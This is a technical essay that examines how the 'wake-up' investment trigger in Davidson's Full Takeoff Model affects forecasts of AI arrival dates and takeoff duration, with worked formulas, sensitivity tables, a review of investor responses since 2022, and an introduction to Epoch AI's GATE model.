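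Computing capacity can grow quickly even when supply is limited. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If FLOP per dollar improved by 49%, in line with its recent trend, the number of chips grew by about 74%, an instantaneous rate of 56%. That is slightly faster than the trend since 2024. Individual suppliers can grow even faster for short periods. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second.

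The FTM has a single growth rate for the number of chips, so a modeller has to combine these limits into one figure. The scarcest component should determine that figure. If logic production could grow by 80% a year but HBM by only 40%, the number of finished chips would grow by about 40%, unless designers found ways to use less memory per chip. The rate should also change over time, as new factories relieve one shortage and expose another.

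A shortage also makes the training share more expensive to raise. A developer can still enlarge its largest run by taking chips from other work, but customers are offering higher prices for those same chips.

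## Testing how the trigger changes arrival dates and takeoff duration

Moving the trigger changes how long a simulation spends at the slower rates of spending growth. This shifts the arrival date more when the speeds before and after wake-up are further apart. A formula with only two speeds can illustrate the effect, though it is not part of the FTM and leaves out AI's own contribution to research.

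Suppose effective compute has to grow by D OOMs before AI can do all cognitive tasks, and the trigger lies x OOMs ahead. If effective compute grows by v₀ OOMs a year before wake-up and v₁ afterwards, then:

years until arrival = x ÷ v₀ + (D − x) ÷ v₁

If full automation is eight OOMs away, and progress runs at v₀ = 0.3 OOMs per year before wake-up and v₁ = 0.5 after it, a trigger three OOMs away gives wake-up after 10 years and full automation 10 years later. If the trigger is four OOMs away, wake-up comes after 13.3 years and full automation 8 years later, for a total of 21.3 years. Each extra OOM before the trigger delays full automation by 1/v₀ − 1/v₁ years, here 1.3, regardless of the total distance.

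At speeds of 0.45 before wake-up and 0.5 after, the same move adds only 0.2 years. If growth is faster before wake-up than after it, a later trigger brings arrival forward. At 0.8 before and 0.7 after, each OOM of delay makes arrival about two months earlier. A modeller who updates only the rates before wake-up will get this result.

Davidson's settings include several growth rates, so the modeller has to choose which to enter. Before wake-up, effective compute grows by 0.54 OOMs a year until 2030 and by about 0.3 a year after that. Postponing wake-up from 2027 to 2029 therefore barely delays arrival, while each OOM by which wake-up is postponed in the 2030s delays arrival by more than a year.

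After wake-up, growth starts near 0.7 OOMs per year, falls to about 0.4 when the training share reaches its ceiling, and climbs back to 0.5 after about ten years as research accumulates. The right value for v₁ is the speed shortly before arrival. A rising training share adds the same number of OOMs whether wake-up comes early or late, provided the share reaches its ceiling before arrival, so it doesn't affect a comparison between two triggers. Using the initial 0.7 would overstate how much a later trigger delays arrival, at 1.9 years per OOM.

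### Converting trigger levels into years

The FTM's code specifies the compute needed for a few levels of automation and interpolates between them on a logarithmic scale. With the best-guess settings, the 6% trigger falls at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The table applies the two-speed formula to other trigger levels on the same curve.

| Trigger level | Effective compute | Change in arrival, speeds 0.3 and 0.5 | Change in arrival, speeds 0.45 and 0.5 |
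|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 0.8 years earlier | 0.1 years earlier |
| 6% | 4.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP | none | none |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ FLOP | 0.6 years later | 0.1 years later |
| 20% | 10³² FLOP | 1.8 years later | 0.3 years later |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10³³ FLOP | 4.0 years later | 0.7 years later |

Davidson's other judgements are consistent with a trigger anywhere between about 1% and 20%. Even at the more sensitive pair of speeds, moving the trigger across that whole range shifts arrival by only about 2.5 years, because less than two OOMs separate the two levels. Lowering the trigger to 1%, to represent investors who respond to demonstrations, brings arrival forward by less than a year.

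### Why takeoff duration responds differently

Takeoff duration is the time from 20% automation to 100%. With two constant speeds and a trigger below 20%, all of takeoff happens at the faster speed. If that speed is 0.5 OOMs a year, a gap of four OOMs takes eight years to cross for any trigger below 20%.

If the trigger is above 20%, wake-up happens during takeoff. If it happens only once AI can automate half of all tasks, AI crosses the first 1.7 OOMs of the gap at the slower speed. At 0.3 OOMs per year before wake-up and 0.5 after, takeoff then lasts 10.3 years.

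A trigger below 20% can still affect takeoff by changing the conditions when takeoff begins. If wake-up was recent, much of the rise in the training share may still be to come, which speeds takeoff up. But faster research spending will have had little time to add to the cumulative total, which slows takeoff down. The next table shows both effects, using Davidson's growth rates after wake-up, a training share that grows at 75% a year, and the delays in hardware and software research. It again leaves out AI's own help. "Room" is how much the training share can still grow at the time of wake-up.

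| Trigger level | Takeoff with no room | Takeoff with 1 OOM of room | Takeoff with 2 OOMs of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 years | 8.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 6% | 8.6 years | 8.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 20% | 9.8 years | 7.7 years | 5.7 years |

If the training share cannot grow, a later trigger lengthens takeoff because FLOP per dollar is improving more slowly when takeoff begins. The rate is 26% a year with a 20% trigger, compared with about 44% with a 1% trigger. If the share can grow by one order of magnitude, a later trigger shortens takeoff. With a 20% trigger, the whole increase is still to come when takeoff begins, whereas with a 1% trigger about nine-tenths of it has already happened.

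Oddly, takeoff in the first row lasts longer with one OOM of room than with none. Takeoff always begins at 10³² FLOP of effective compute, and effective compute reaches that level sooner when the training share is rising. By then, chips and algorithms have had less time to improve, and most of the room has been used. Early spending therefore slows takeoff by using up the training share, and it also leaves more of the progress in chips and algorithms until later.

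All these differences shrink when AI helps speed up its own development. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, this help shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about five. If it shortened the takeoffs in the middle column in the same proportion, they would last between 3.2 and 3.6 years, and moving the trigger from 1% to 20% would change their length by only about five months.

The choice of starting point matters more. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests measuring takeoff from wake-up by default, so that readers have one less milestone to follow. With one OOM of room, the simple calculation gives 11.6 years from wake-up to full automation for a 1% trigger, 10.4 for 6% and 7.7 for 20%. Takeoff looks much faster with a high trigger mainly because the measurement starts later.

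### What the FTM produced in 2023

Davidson and Epoch AI used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. For most inputs, Davidson chose a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Each of the 10,000 runs drew these inputs with equal probability from the range below the best guess or the range above it, and uniformly on a logarithmic scale within each range.

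Epoch's published instructions for the code describe the outer values as the 5th and 95th percentiles. But Davidson says his sampled values never fall outside them, so if that description is right, the simulation leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of possibilities for each input.

The sampling rules set a 1% limit on what AI could already automate, so no run with a 6% trigger began with wake-up in the past. When the computer redrew inputs to stay within that limit, it kept the sampled value for the compute needed for full automation, because Bio Anchors had already adjusted that distribution to reflect how far away such AI seemed. Because investment growth rates were correlated, investment in chips, research and training either all grew rapidly after wake-up or all grew slowly in a typical run.

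*Monte Carlo analysis*, a page on the model's website, gives a median arrival date of 2043 and a median takeoff duration of 2.9 years. It also gives the distribution of wake-up years, with decimals for fractions of a year, so 2036.6 is the summer of 2036.

| Percentile | Wake-up | 20% automation | Full automation | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2026.6 | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 years |
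| 20th | 2028.7 | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.2 years |
| 50th | 2036.6 | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 years |
| 80th | 2055.3 | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 years |
| 90th | 2083.1 | 2088.2 | 2100 or later | 12.5 years |

These dates reflect Davidson's beliefs in 2023, before the surge in AI investment, and are no longer good forecasts, but they still show how the model behaves. The middle 80% of wake-up dates span more than 56 years, far more than any reasonable change in the trigger could produce. The median wake-up date is 1.7 years before the median date for 20% automation, close to the two years in the simple calculation with one OOM of room.

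However, subtracting one column from another is risky because the runs are ranked separately for each column. The median dates for 20% and full automation are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years. Davidson also calculates takeoff duration only from the 89% of runs that reach full automation before 2100.

The model's mathematical companion, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median arrival date of 2045 and a median takeoff duration of 3.6 years instead. The gap between the two arrival dates is about as large as the change from moving the trigger from 6% to 20% in the two-speed formula.

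The median takeoff is shorter than the five years in the best-guess simulation for two reasons. The redrawing made the typical effective FLOP gap smaller, which cut takeoff to about four years. In some runs, research is also much easier to automate than other work, which cut it to about three.

Davidson's own forecast differs from these results because he also allows for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the FTM ignores. He keeps a median of three years but widens the range, with a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years.

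### How the trigger compares with other inputs

Bio Anchors has no wake-up, so comparing it with the FTM roughly shows how much faster spending matters. Davidson estimates that faster growth in spending on the largest training run brings arrival forward by about two years, and that help from AI that falls short of full automation brings it forward by about six. Other features of the FTM delay arrival, so the best-guess date moves only from 2050 to 2044. The full effect is larger than this six-year difference because the 2050 date is for transformative AI, which Davidson considers easier to build than AI that could automate all cognitive work.

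The two-year figure captures only part of wake-up's effect, because it leaves out the faster growth in research budgets that wake-up also starts. Some of the six years also depends on wake-up, because that is when developers start giving AI researchers a rapidly growing share of the world's computing power. The comparison does show that a model can put wake-up in the wrong year and still get most of its acceleration from automation.

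The compute needed for full automation has a much larger effect. When Davidson repeated the simulation with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, median arrival moved from 2043 to about 2034 and median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), *GATE* sets this requirement using the same method as Bio Anchors. Agreement between the FTM and *GATE* on dates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

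Davidson also ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff duration. The most important were, in order:

1. the effective compute needed for full automation
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much effort goes to waste when more researchers work at once
4. how much software improves for each doubling of research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how far the tasks that still need people hold back research
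7. how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer

Neither the trigger nor any of the spending growth rates is on the list. Epoch's test sets one input at a time to its conservative and then its aggressive value, keeps the others at their best guesses, and ranks the inputs by how much takeoff duration changes. Ranking by duration largely explains the trigger's absence, because a trigger below 20% has little effect on duration. It can still move arrival by a year or more, so ranking by arrival date would be a fairer test of the trigger.

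An input's rank also depends on the range the modeller tries. At speeds of 0.3 and 0.5, varying the trigger between 3% and 10% moves arrival by about 1.1 years, while varying it between 1% and 50% moves it by 4.8 years. Neither result means much unless the modeller reports the range with it. Epoch AI itself describes this sensitivity analysis as superficial.

### When harder tasks bring wake-up forward

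The effective FLOP gap ranks high partly because of the trigger. In the FTM's code, the gap sets the spacing of the whole difficulty curve, including the part below 20%. The code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so widening the gap lengthens every step. The code puts 10% automation one and a half steps below the 20% mark, 5% two and a half steps below and 0% three and a half steps below.

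Strangely, this means that investors in the model can recognise AI's value sooner when the hardest tasks need more compute. Suppose a modeller decides that AI needs 10³⁹ FLOP to do the hardest tasks, instead of 10³⁶, but has learned nothing new about easier tasks. To keep 20% automation at 10³² FLOP, the modeller must widen the gap from four OOMs to seven. The 6% mark then drops from about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁹, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier.

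A critic who traced this result through the code also tried the opposite case, in which AI able to do 20% of tasks needs only one clever technique to do the rest, so the gap almost disappears. The 6% mark rises almost to the 20% mark, and wake-up comes three years later. Full automation comes only a little over a year earlier, even though the hardest tasks have become thousands of times easier.

The critic's remedy was to tie the early thresholds to the 20% mark. On the best-guess curve, 10% automation takes 14% of the compute needed for 20% automation, and 5% takes a little under 4%. With those ratios fixed, wake-up does not move in either case, and the clever technique brings full automation forward by 3.4 years. Most of that gain disappears under the original curve, because investors wake up and AI starts helping with research later.

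One argument for the original curve is that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. The remedy removes that connection entirely. But the strength of the connection is an empirical judgement, and a modeller should be able to set it separately, most simply by entering the trigger's compute requirement directly. Davidson's preferred spacing, with equal distances from 1% to 20% and from 20% to 100%, shortens the forecast by a little over two years, partly because wake-up happens earlier.

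### Varying the trigger together with other inputs

The reviewer of Davidson's work objects more generally to Epoch's test. Changing one input while keeping the rest at their defaults is misleading if that input's effect is very different at other settings. The trigger is an example, because its effect can change sign. At speeds of 0.3 and 0.5, a later trigger delays arrival by 1.3 years per OOM, and a modeller who saw only that result would not expect the delay to vanish when the speeds are equal.

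The reviewer proposes averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, and doing the same for every pair of inputs to find out how they interact. The reviewer also asks for the correlation between each input and the results across all the Monte Carlo runs. This correlation measures how much a forecaster would learn from discovering an input's true value, but not what would happen if only that input changed. In Davidson's runs, for example, fast growth in chip production usually comes with fast growth in research, so chip production will correlate with early arrival partly because of the research, even though speeding up chip production alone might have much less effect.

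Interactions between parameters can be large. The 2025 update to the FTM, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, made two changes to a model that had predicted full automation in about 2040. On its own, faster growth in computing and algorithms moved the date to late 2034, and a lower compute requirement, based on an estimate of what AI could already automate, moved it to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028. The combined shift was about 11 years, less than the 13 from adding the separate shifts of roughly five and eight, because each order of magnitude removed from the requirement saves less time when growth is faster.

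A better test of the trigger would therefore also vary the speeds on both sides of it and the effective FLOP gap. The two-speed formula gives an idea of what to expect. On the original difficulty curve, the distance between 1% and 20% automation is always 47% of the gap. Moving the trigger from 1% to 20% changes the arrival date by these amounts:

| Speeds before and after wake-up (OOMs a year) | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 7 OOMs |
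|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 1.3 years later | 2.5 years later | 4.4 years later |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 2.0 years later | 3.9 years later | 6.9 years later |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.7 years later | 1.4 years later | 2.5 years later |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.7 years earlier | 1.4 years earlier | 2.5 years earlier |

These twelve results average about 1.7 years later, but most of them are far from that average. The modeller should therefore report each result as well as the average.

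Running the same test in the FTM would take no more computing than Davidson's original simulation. Six trigger levels, three speeds on each side and three gaps make 162 combinations. The modeller could run each one with 30 random draws of the remaining inputs. Using the same 30 draws for every combination ensures that any difference between them comes from the four inputs under test and not from chance.

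The modeller should run the whole set twice, for a total of 9,720 runs, once keeping the compute for 20% automation fixed as the gap changes and once keeping the compute for full automation fixed. Both versions need a separate entry for the trigger's compute requirement, or changing the gap will also move wake-up.

Each speed should represent a consistent set of growth rates for chips, research and the training share. Combinations in which growth slows at wake-up belong in a separate group, since they would need another explanation, such as an electricity shortage. For every run, the modeller should record the years of wake-up, 20% automation and full automation, and how much further the training share can grow when takeoff begins. Without that last figure, the modeller cannot tell whether a fast takeoff came from a late wake-up or from rapid research.

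The test should also change related inputs together, because evidence about one can be evidence about another. With the compute for full automation fixed, widening the gap alone makes full automation come sooner, because AI starts to help with research earlier. But a modeller who believes in a wide gap because many tasks are awkward to automate also has reason to expect unautomated tasks to hold back research more, and AI to gain less from thinking for longer. Changing all three inputs together can make full automation come later.

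## Choosing between a single switch and gradual or staggered recognition

In the FTM, every kind of spending speeds up in the same time step. An AI company testing a new system, a memory manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory and a finance ministry all respond to the same 6% trigger. A modeller can replace the switch with a gradual rise, give each group its own trigger, or let recognition fade again. These alternatives are more realistic, but they need inputs that nobody has measured well.

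### One switch for all spending

Let A be the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate and T the trigger level. For each kind of spending, the FTM's rule is:

growth rate = rate before wake-up, until A first reaches T

growth rate = rate after wake-up, from then on

Wake-up changes five growth rates, so the rule needs a value for each rate before and after wake-up, plus one trigger level and the ceilings. To calibrate the trigger, a modeller would look for a time when all five rates rose together, then estimate how much AI could automate at that point.

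A single trigger is easy to vary, either by hand on Epoch AI's website or with one command in Epoch's code. Testing six trigger levels together with the speeds and the effective FLOP gap takes only 162 combinations. Giving each of four groups its own trigger with six levels would raise that to almost 35,000 combinations, or over a million runs with 30 random draws for each.

The data are also too weak to support many more inputs. There has been only one AI investment boom on this scale, and a modeller could reproduce it exactly by adding enough triggers and delays, without learning anything about the next ten years.

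A single switch may be good enough for estimating takeoff duration. If every group has responded by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks, as the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes, the order in which they responded affects what follows only indirectly.

However, varying the trigger level does not test the single-switch rule. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* warns that the FTM's assumptions about the form of its equations "could just be completely off". Trying every trigger from 1% to 50% would not reveal such an error, because spending would still all speed up at once in every run. Even in Davidson's random draws, which let the growth rates for chips and research differ, both rates changed at the same moment.

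### A gradual rise

Investors do not all change their minds on the same day. To represent this, a modeller can use a weight, w, that rises from 0 to 1 as AI improves:

growth rate = rate before + w × (rate after − rate before)

w = 1 ÷ [1 + (T ÷ A)^k]

T is now the level of automation at which recognition is half complete. The only new input is k, which sets how abrupt the change is. The table shows w for a trigger of 6%.

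| Share of tasks AI could automate | w when k = 2 | w when k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12% | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.92 | almost 1 |

One interpretation of w is the share of investment money controlled by people who accept that AI will be worth trillions of dollars a year. To help set k, researchers could then ask fund managers and company directors how much AI would have to automate before they spent more. If most gave similar answers, k would be high. But people are poor at predicting their own reactions, so evidence of what they spent would be better.

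Fitting the curve to actual spending requires a reliable estimate of A, and none exists. For late 2025, the Remote Labor Index gave 2.5% and the Iceberg Index 11.7%. With k = 2, the first figure implies that recognition was 15% complete, and the second implies 79%.

Fortunately, the shape of the rise may not matter much. As an illustration, suppose the speed at which effective compute grows rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5 OOMs a year over a stretch of two OOMs. Crossing the stretch takes:

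2 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) ÷ 0.2 = 5.1 years

If the speed instead jumps from 0.3 to 0.5 at the midpoint, the first OOM takes 3.3 years and the second takes two, for a total of 5.3 years. The gradual rise finishes less than three months sooner, because it saves about five and a half months on the first OOM but loses almost three on the second.

The position of the change matters more than its shape. At these speeds, moving its centre by one OOM changes the arrival date by 1.3 years, so moving it by a sixth of an OOM has as much effect as the difference in shape.

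It is easy to move the centre by accident when replacing a switch with a gradual rise. On the FTM's best-guess curve, the stretch from 0% to 20% of tasks automated is an obvious choice for the rise because it spans exactly two OOMs, but its midpoint is at about 9% automation, not 6%. With a switch at 6%, AI crosses this stretch in 4.9 years, so using the gradual rise instead delays full automation by about two months, even though spending starts to speed up earlier.

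If the speed rises in proportion to the share of tasks rather than the number of OOMs, crossing takes 5.2 years, because AI gains most of those tasks near the end of the stretch.

The choice between a gradual rise and a single jump has a larger effect when the starting and final speeds are further apart. If the speed goes from 0.3 to 0.8 OOMs a year over a stretch of two OOMs, the stretch takes 3.9 years with a steady rise and 4.6 years with a jump at the midpoint. Doubling the length of the stretch doubles the difference.

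### Separate triggers for separate groups

A gradual rise still treats chip buyers, chip makers and financiers as one group, even though they have different information. An AI company can test a system months before anyone outside sees it, while a lender may rely on published accounts and customer contracts. Chip makers know how many chips customers have ordered, but may not know whether those customers will keep ordering after a new factory opens.

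Organisations also differ in how much they can spend. A start-up that is certain AI will transform the economy can spend only what it earns or raises from others. A large cloud company can pay for data centres out of its profits, and a government can raise taxes or borrow.

To include these differences, a modeller can give each group its own trigger level and delay. A group's growth rates then change once AI has been past that group's trigger for the length of the delay. With four groups, the model has eight of these inputs, seven more than with the single switch.

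| Group | What it controls in the model | Evidence for its trigger and delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Training share, software researchers, computing for AI researchers | Hiring, computing budgets, size of training runs |
| Chip makers | Number of chips, hardware research | Factory investment, research budgets |
| Capital markets | How far others can spend beyond their earnings | Fundraising, loans, bond sales |
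| Governments | Subsidies, public research, limits on trade | Budgets, contracts, export rules |

Capital markets and governments have no spending rates of their own in the FTM, so the modeller would have to add equations for them. The modeller also needs a rule for what happens when the groups disagree:

chips delivered = the smallest of what buyers want, what they can pay for and what manufacturers can make

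If AI companies want 50% more chips and can finance 40% more, but manufacturers can make only 20% more, deliveries rise by 20%. Earlier recognition by AI companies would not change the number of chips delivered that year, though it could still increase the share the companies use for training.

Bond yields may be hard to use for calibrating the trigger for capital markets, even though they reflect investors' expectations every day, because they may not move in the direction standard theory predicts. In that theory, people who expect to be much richer save less, so belief in an AI boom should raise long-term yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes research that found the reverse. Andrews and Farboodi estimated that a set of AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term US government bond yields by 1.5 percentage points in total, compared with an average yield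 of about 4.25%.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* replicates this result but finds the opposite for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the median release of such a model. The total effect across both kinds of release is hard to distinguish from zero, so bond yields do not give a usable date for wake-up. How much data-centre companies borrow, and how much interest they pay, is more direct evidence of whether investors will fund more chips.

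### How one group can persuade another

Separate triggers are also incomplete if one group's spending persuades the others to respond sooner. Suppose that, on their own, AI companies would respond at 2% automation, cloud companies at 4%, lenders at 6% and governments at 8%. Suppose also that each group that responds lowers the trigger of every group still waiting by one percentage point. Cloud companies then respond at 3%, lenders at 4% and governments at 5%.

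If each group's response lowers the remaining triggers by two percentage points, all four groups respond at 2%. The first response lowers the cloud companies' trigger to 2%, their response then lowers the lenders' trigger to 2%, and so on. Strong persuasion therefore produces a single switch again, set at the level that convinces the first group. This is a reason to keep the FTM's rule but test trigger levels well below 6%.

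Estimating the strength of persuasion is much harder than adding it to the model. Four groups can influence one another in 12 ways, and data from a single boom are not enough to estimate all of these effects well. Groups that seem to copy one another may instead be responding to the same demonstration.

### Recognition that can reverse

Investors can lose confidence in AI, but the FTM's trigger cannot represent this because the share of tasks AI could automate does not normally fall. A reversible rule needs another variable. For example, spending could return to slower growth if AI revenue stayed below a chosen fraction of AI investment for two years, and speed up again when revenue recovered. This rule adds three inputs (the fraction, the waiting time and the growth rate during the slump) and requires an equation for AI revenue.

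A simpler version gives each year after wake-up a fixed probability of starting a slump. The modeller must choose that probability, the length of the slump and the growth rate during it. Past booms give some idea of the size of the fall. For example, NASA's budget shrank by about 11% a year from its 1966 peak until 1970.

Governments can reverse spending decisions quickly. In October 2023, the British government chose Edinburgh as the site of a supercomputer expected to cost about £800 million. A new government shelved the project in August 2024, then promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer there in June 2025. The decision to shelve it probably had more to do with the budget than with doubts about AI, but a model of spending has to include both.

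A slump delays full automation by less than its own length, because the chips already built and the research already done remain useful. If the speed falls from 0.5 to 0.3 OOMs a year for s years, the delay is:

s × (1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.5) = 0.4s

A three-year slump therefore delays arrival by 1.2 years. If effective compute stopped growing altogether, the delay would be the full three years.

If recognition is reversible, AI might automate the easier office tasks and then stall because developers lack good training data for the rest. Investors would cut back, and takeoff could last more than a decade even if full automation needed little additional computing. This outcome is unlikely with the FTM's one-way switch, because investment would keep growing quickly throughout.

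### When chip makers respond late

The order of responses matters most when one group controls something the others cannot replace. Suppose AI companies respond when AI can automate 6% of tasks, but chip makers do not start expanding until four years later. On the best-guess curve, full automation is 5.3 OOMs away at the 6% point. For simplicity, better chips and software together add 0.25 OOMs a year, and AI does not help with research. The training share grows by 75% a year until it has risen tenfold. The number of chips grows at an instantaneous rate of 20% a year before chip makers start expanding and 50% a year afterwards.

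| Years after AI companies respond | Growth if chip makers expand at once | Growth if they expand four years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.79 OOMs a year | 0.66 OOMs a year |
| 3 to 4 | 0.47 OOMs a year | 0.34 OOMs a year |
| After 4 | 0.47 OOMs a year | 0.47 OOMs a year |

Full automation takes 9.2 years if everyone responds together and 10.3 if chip makers are late. The delay of 1.1 years is about five times the difference between the gradual rise and the jump in the earlier illustration. It comes from the growth in chips lost during the four years, divided by the speed shortly before arrival:

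4 × 0.13 ÷ 0.47 = 1.1 years

Takeoff also lasts about nine months longer. AI reaches 20% automation after two years, when chip makers still have two years to wait, so part of the delay falls within takeoff.

A single later trigger could reproduce the arrival date but not the path to it. If chip makers react late, progress is fast while developers take a growing share of existing chips, slows once that share reaches its ceiling, and speeds up again when the new chips arrive. The slowdown would be caused by a decision about factories made several years earlier, but an observer might think AI had reached a technical limit.

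### The order of responses since 2022

The recent boom gives a first test of whether groups respond at the same time. The table lists an early commitment by each group and the period when its spending, or the money it provided, clearly increased. The dates and amounts come from the companies' and governments' own announcements and accounts, except where the text mentions analysts.

| Group | Early commitment | Clear increase |
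|---|---|---|
| Governments | October 2022: the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | 2024–25 |
| AI companies and their backers | January 2023: Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI | 2023 |
| Chip designers | May 2023: NVIDIA forecasts quarterly revenue of $11 billion, about 50% above analysts' expectations | 2023 |
| Chip manufacturers | July 2023: TSMC plans a packaging plant costing about $2.9 billion | 2025 |
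| Lenders | August 2023: CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrows $2.3 billion against its NVIDIA chips | 2025 |
| Cloud companies | September 2023: Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic | 2024 |

The early commitments all fall within a year, which fits a single switch, but the larger increases are spread over about three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $150 billion on capital investments in each of 2022 and 2023. The total rose to about $230 billion in 2024 and roughly $400 billion in 2025.

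TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, responded later still. Its capital spending fell from $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, the first two years of the boom, partly because demand for phones and computers was weak. Spending rose to $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was nervous about investing so much and had asked cloud companies to show that AI was helping their businesses, which is unusually direct evidence of one group persuading another.

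Memory makers were slow too. In April 2024, 11 months after NVIDIA's forecast, SK hynix, the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, announced that it would build a new memory chip factory in Cheongju, South Korea.

Groups may spend on AI in a different order from the one in which they recognise its value, so the dates of their spending need careful interpretation. Large technology companies sold far more bonds in late 2025, including $30 billion by Meta in October, but lenders may have been willing to buy such bonds earlier, when these companies could still pay for their data centres from profits. The total for cloud companies was flat in 2023 despite a move towards AI, because Amazon was cutting its spending on warehouses.

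Hindsight can also bias the choice of which early commitments to count. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and counting that investment would put the first response more than three years earlier. The American export controls show that officials saw AI's military importance before the boom, but the controls did not raise spending on AI. A model may therefore need a separate trigger for government restrictions, even if governments and investors share one for spending.

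The evidence on the companies fits one trigger followed by different delays better than a separate trigger for each group. The modeller can keep the FTM's switch and add one input, a delay before new chip factories increase production. TSMC's total investment rose about two years after NVIDIA's forecast, and a factory takes two to five years to build, so new capacity would arrive four to seven years after the first surge in demand.

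This delay should apply only to production from new factories, because manufacturers can switch existing ones to AI chips much sooner. The illustration's 20% growth would have been far too low for the years since 2024, when manufacturers could still make that switch on a large scale.

With the illustration's figures, a seven-year delay would postpone full automation by about two years, and a four-year delay would postpone it by 1.1 years. The modeller should run the FTM with each of these delays and with no delay. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* recommends looking for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. One such prediction from the delay is that growth in the number of AI chips should slow as the scope for switching runs out, then recover as the factories that companies began paying for in 2025 and 2026 open.

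## Replacing the trigger with a model of investors' decisions

Whether the trigger is single, gradual or staggered, spending in the model rises because AI has become more capable, regardless of whether anyone profits. Davidson regards this as a significant weakness of the FTM, which, unlike some economic models, does not have firms choose investment to maximise future profits. He suggests that AI firms might struggle to capture the value they create, and so be unable to raise the money for training runs much larger than, say, $5 billion, even after wake-up.

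Such a limit would slow takeoff a great deal. Suppose spending on the largest run stays at $5 billion, while FLOP per dollar and software efficiency each grow at an instantaneous rate of 25% a year. Effective compute then grows at an instantaneous rate of 50% a year, or 0.22 OOMs a year (0.5 ÷ 2.303). Crossing a gap of four OOMs would take about 18 years without AI's help, compared with eight in Davidson's simple estimate. On recent trends, the largest run will cost $5 billion in 2027, so we should soon have evidence about this limit.

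The main alternative to a trigger is to work out how much investment would be worth making. Epoch AI built *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to do this.

### Who decides, and what they want

The model has no separate firms, lenders or governments. A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, controls the whole world economy and divides each year's output between five uses:

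consumption + AI chips + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital ≤ world output

The planner also divides computing power between training new AI systems and running existing ones. The aim is to make people's lifetime consumption as valuable as possible, which means maximising this quantity, added up over all future years t:

e^(−(β − n)t) × [c^(1−η) − 1] ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth, 0.25% a year by default. The discount rate β, 5% a year, makes later consumption count for less. η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The planner therefore has a reason not to impoverish people now to benefit much richer people later.

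By default, Epoch AI gives the planner complete certainty about the path of automation, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task. A computer finds the best plan by repeatedly adjusting five decisions for each of 160 years, 800 numbers in all, until further changes barely improve the plan.

### From computing power to output

Automation in *GATE* depends on effective compute, as in the FTM, but the curve is simpler. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. The share stays there until effective compute reaches a threshold, and then rises by the same amount with every OOM:

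share automated = 10% + 90% × (OOMs above the threshold ÷ OOMs from the threshold to full automation)

The default settings put the threshold at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP and full automation at 10³⁶·⁵, so each OOM between them adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks automated. Letting AI think for longer can make up for a training run that is up to 2.5 OOMs too small. The tasks include physical work, so the percentages are not comparable with Davidson's 6%.

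The model's units are also inconsistent. It measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, but takes its requirement for full automation from Bio Anchors, which used 2020 algorithms. If software efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2020 and 2025, which is Epoch AI's assumption for 2025, the mismatch makes full automation require about one order of magnitude more effective compute than Bio Anchors implied.

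Automated tasks then raise output through a standard formula:

output = constant × (effective labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

Effective labour combines the work of people and AI on every task, and a shortage on any task holds back the total. If AI labour is unlimited on a share f of tasks and people divide their time evenly among the rest, effective labour rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f)^2.54. With capital held constant, output is then 1.8 times as high at 30% automation as with none, 3.1 times at 50% and 14 times at 80%. Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first ones, so a planner who foresees this will start investing in it early.

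### How adjustment costs slow the build-up

The planner cannot buy any number of chips at a constant price, because rapid expansion runs into supply limits. *GATE* represents these with an adjustment cost. Let x be the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock. With the default settings, the average cost compared with a world without supply limits is:

[(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x

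| Computing power added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost compared with no supply limits |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
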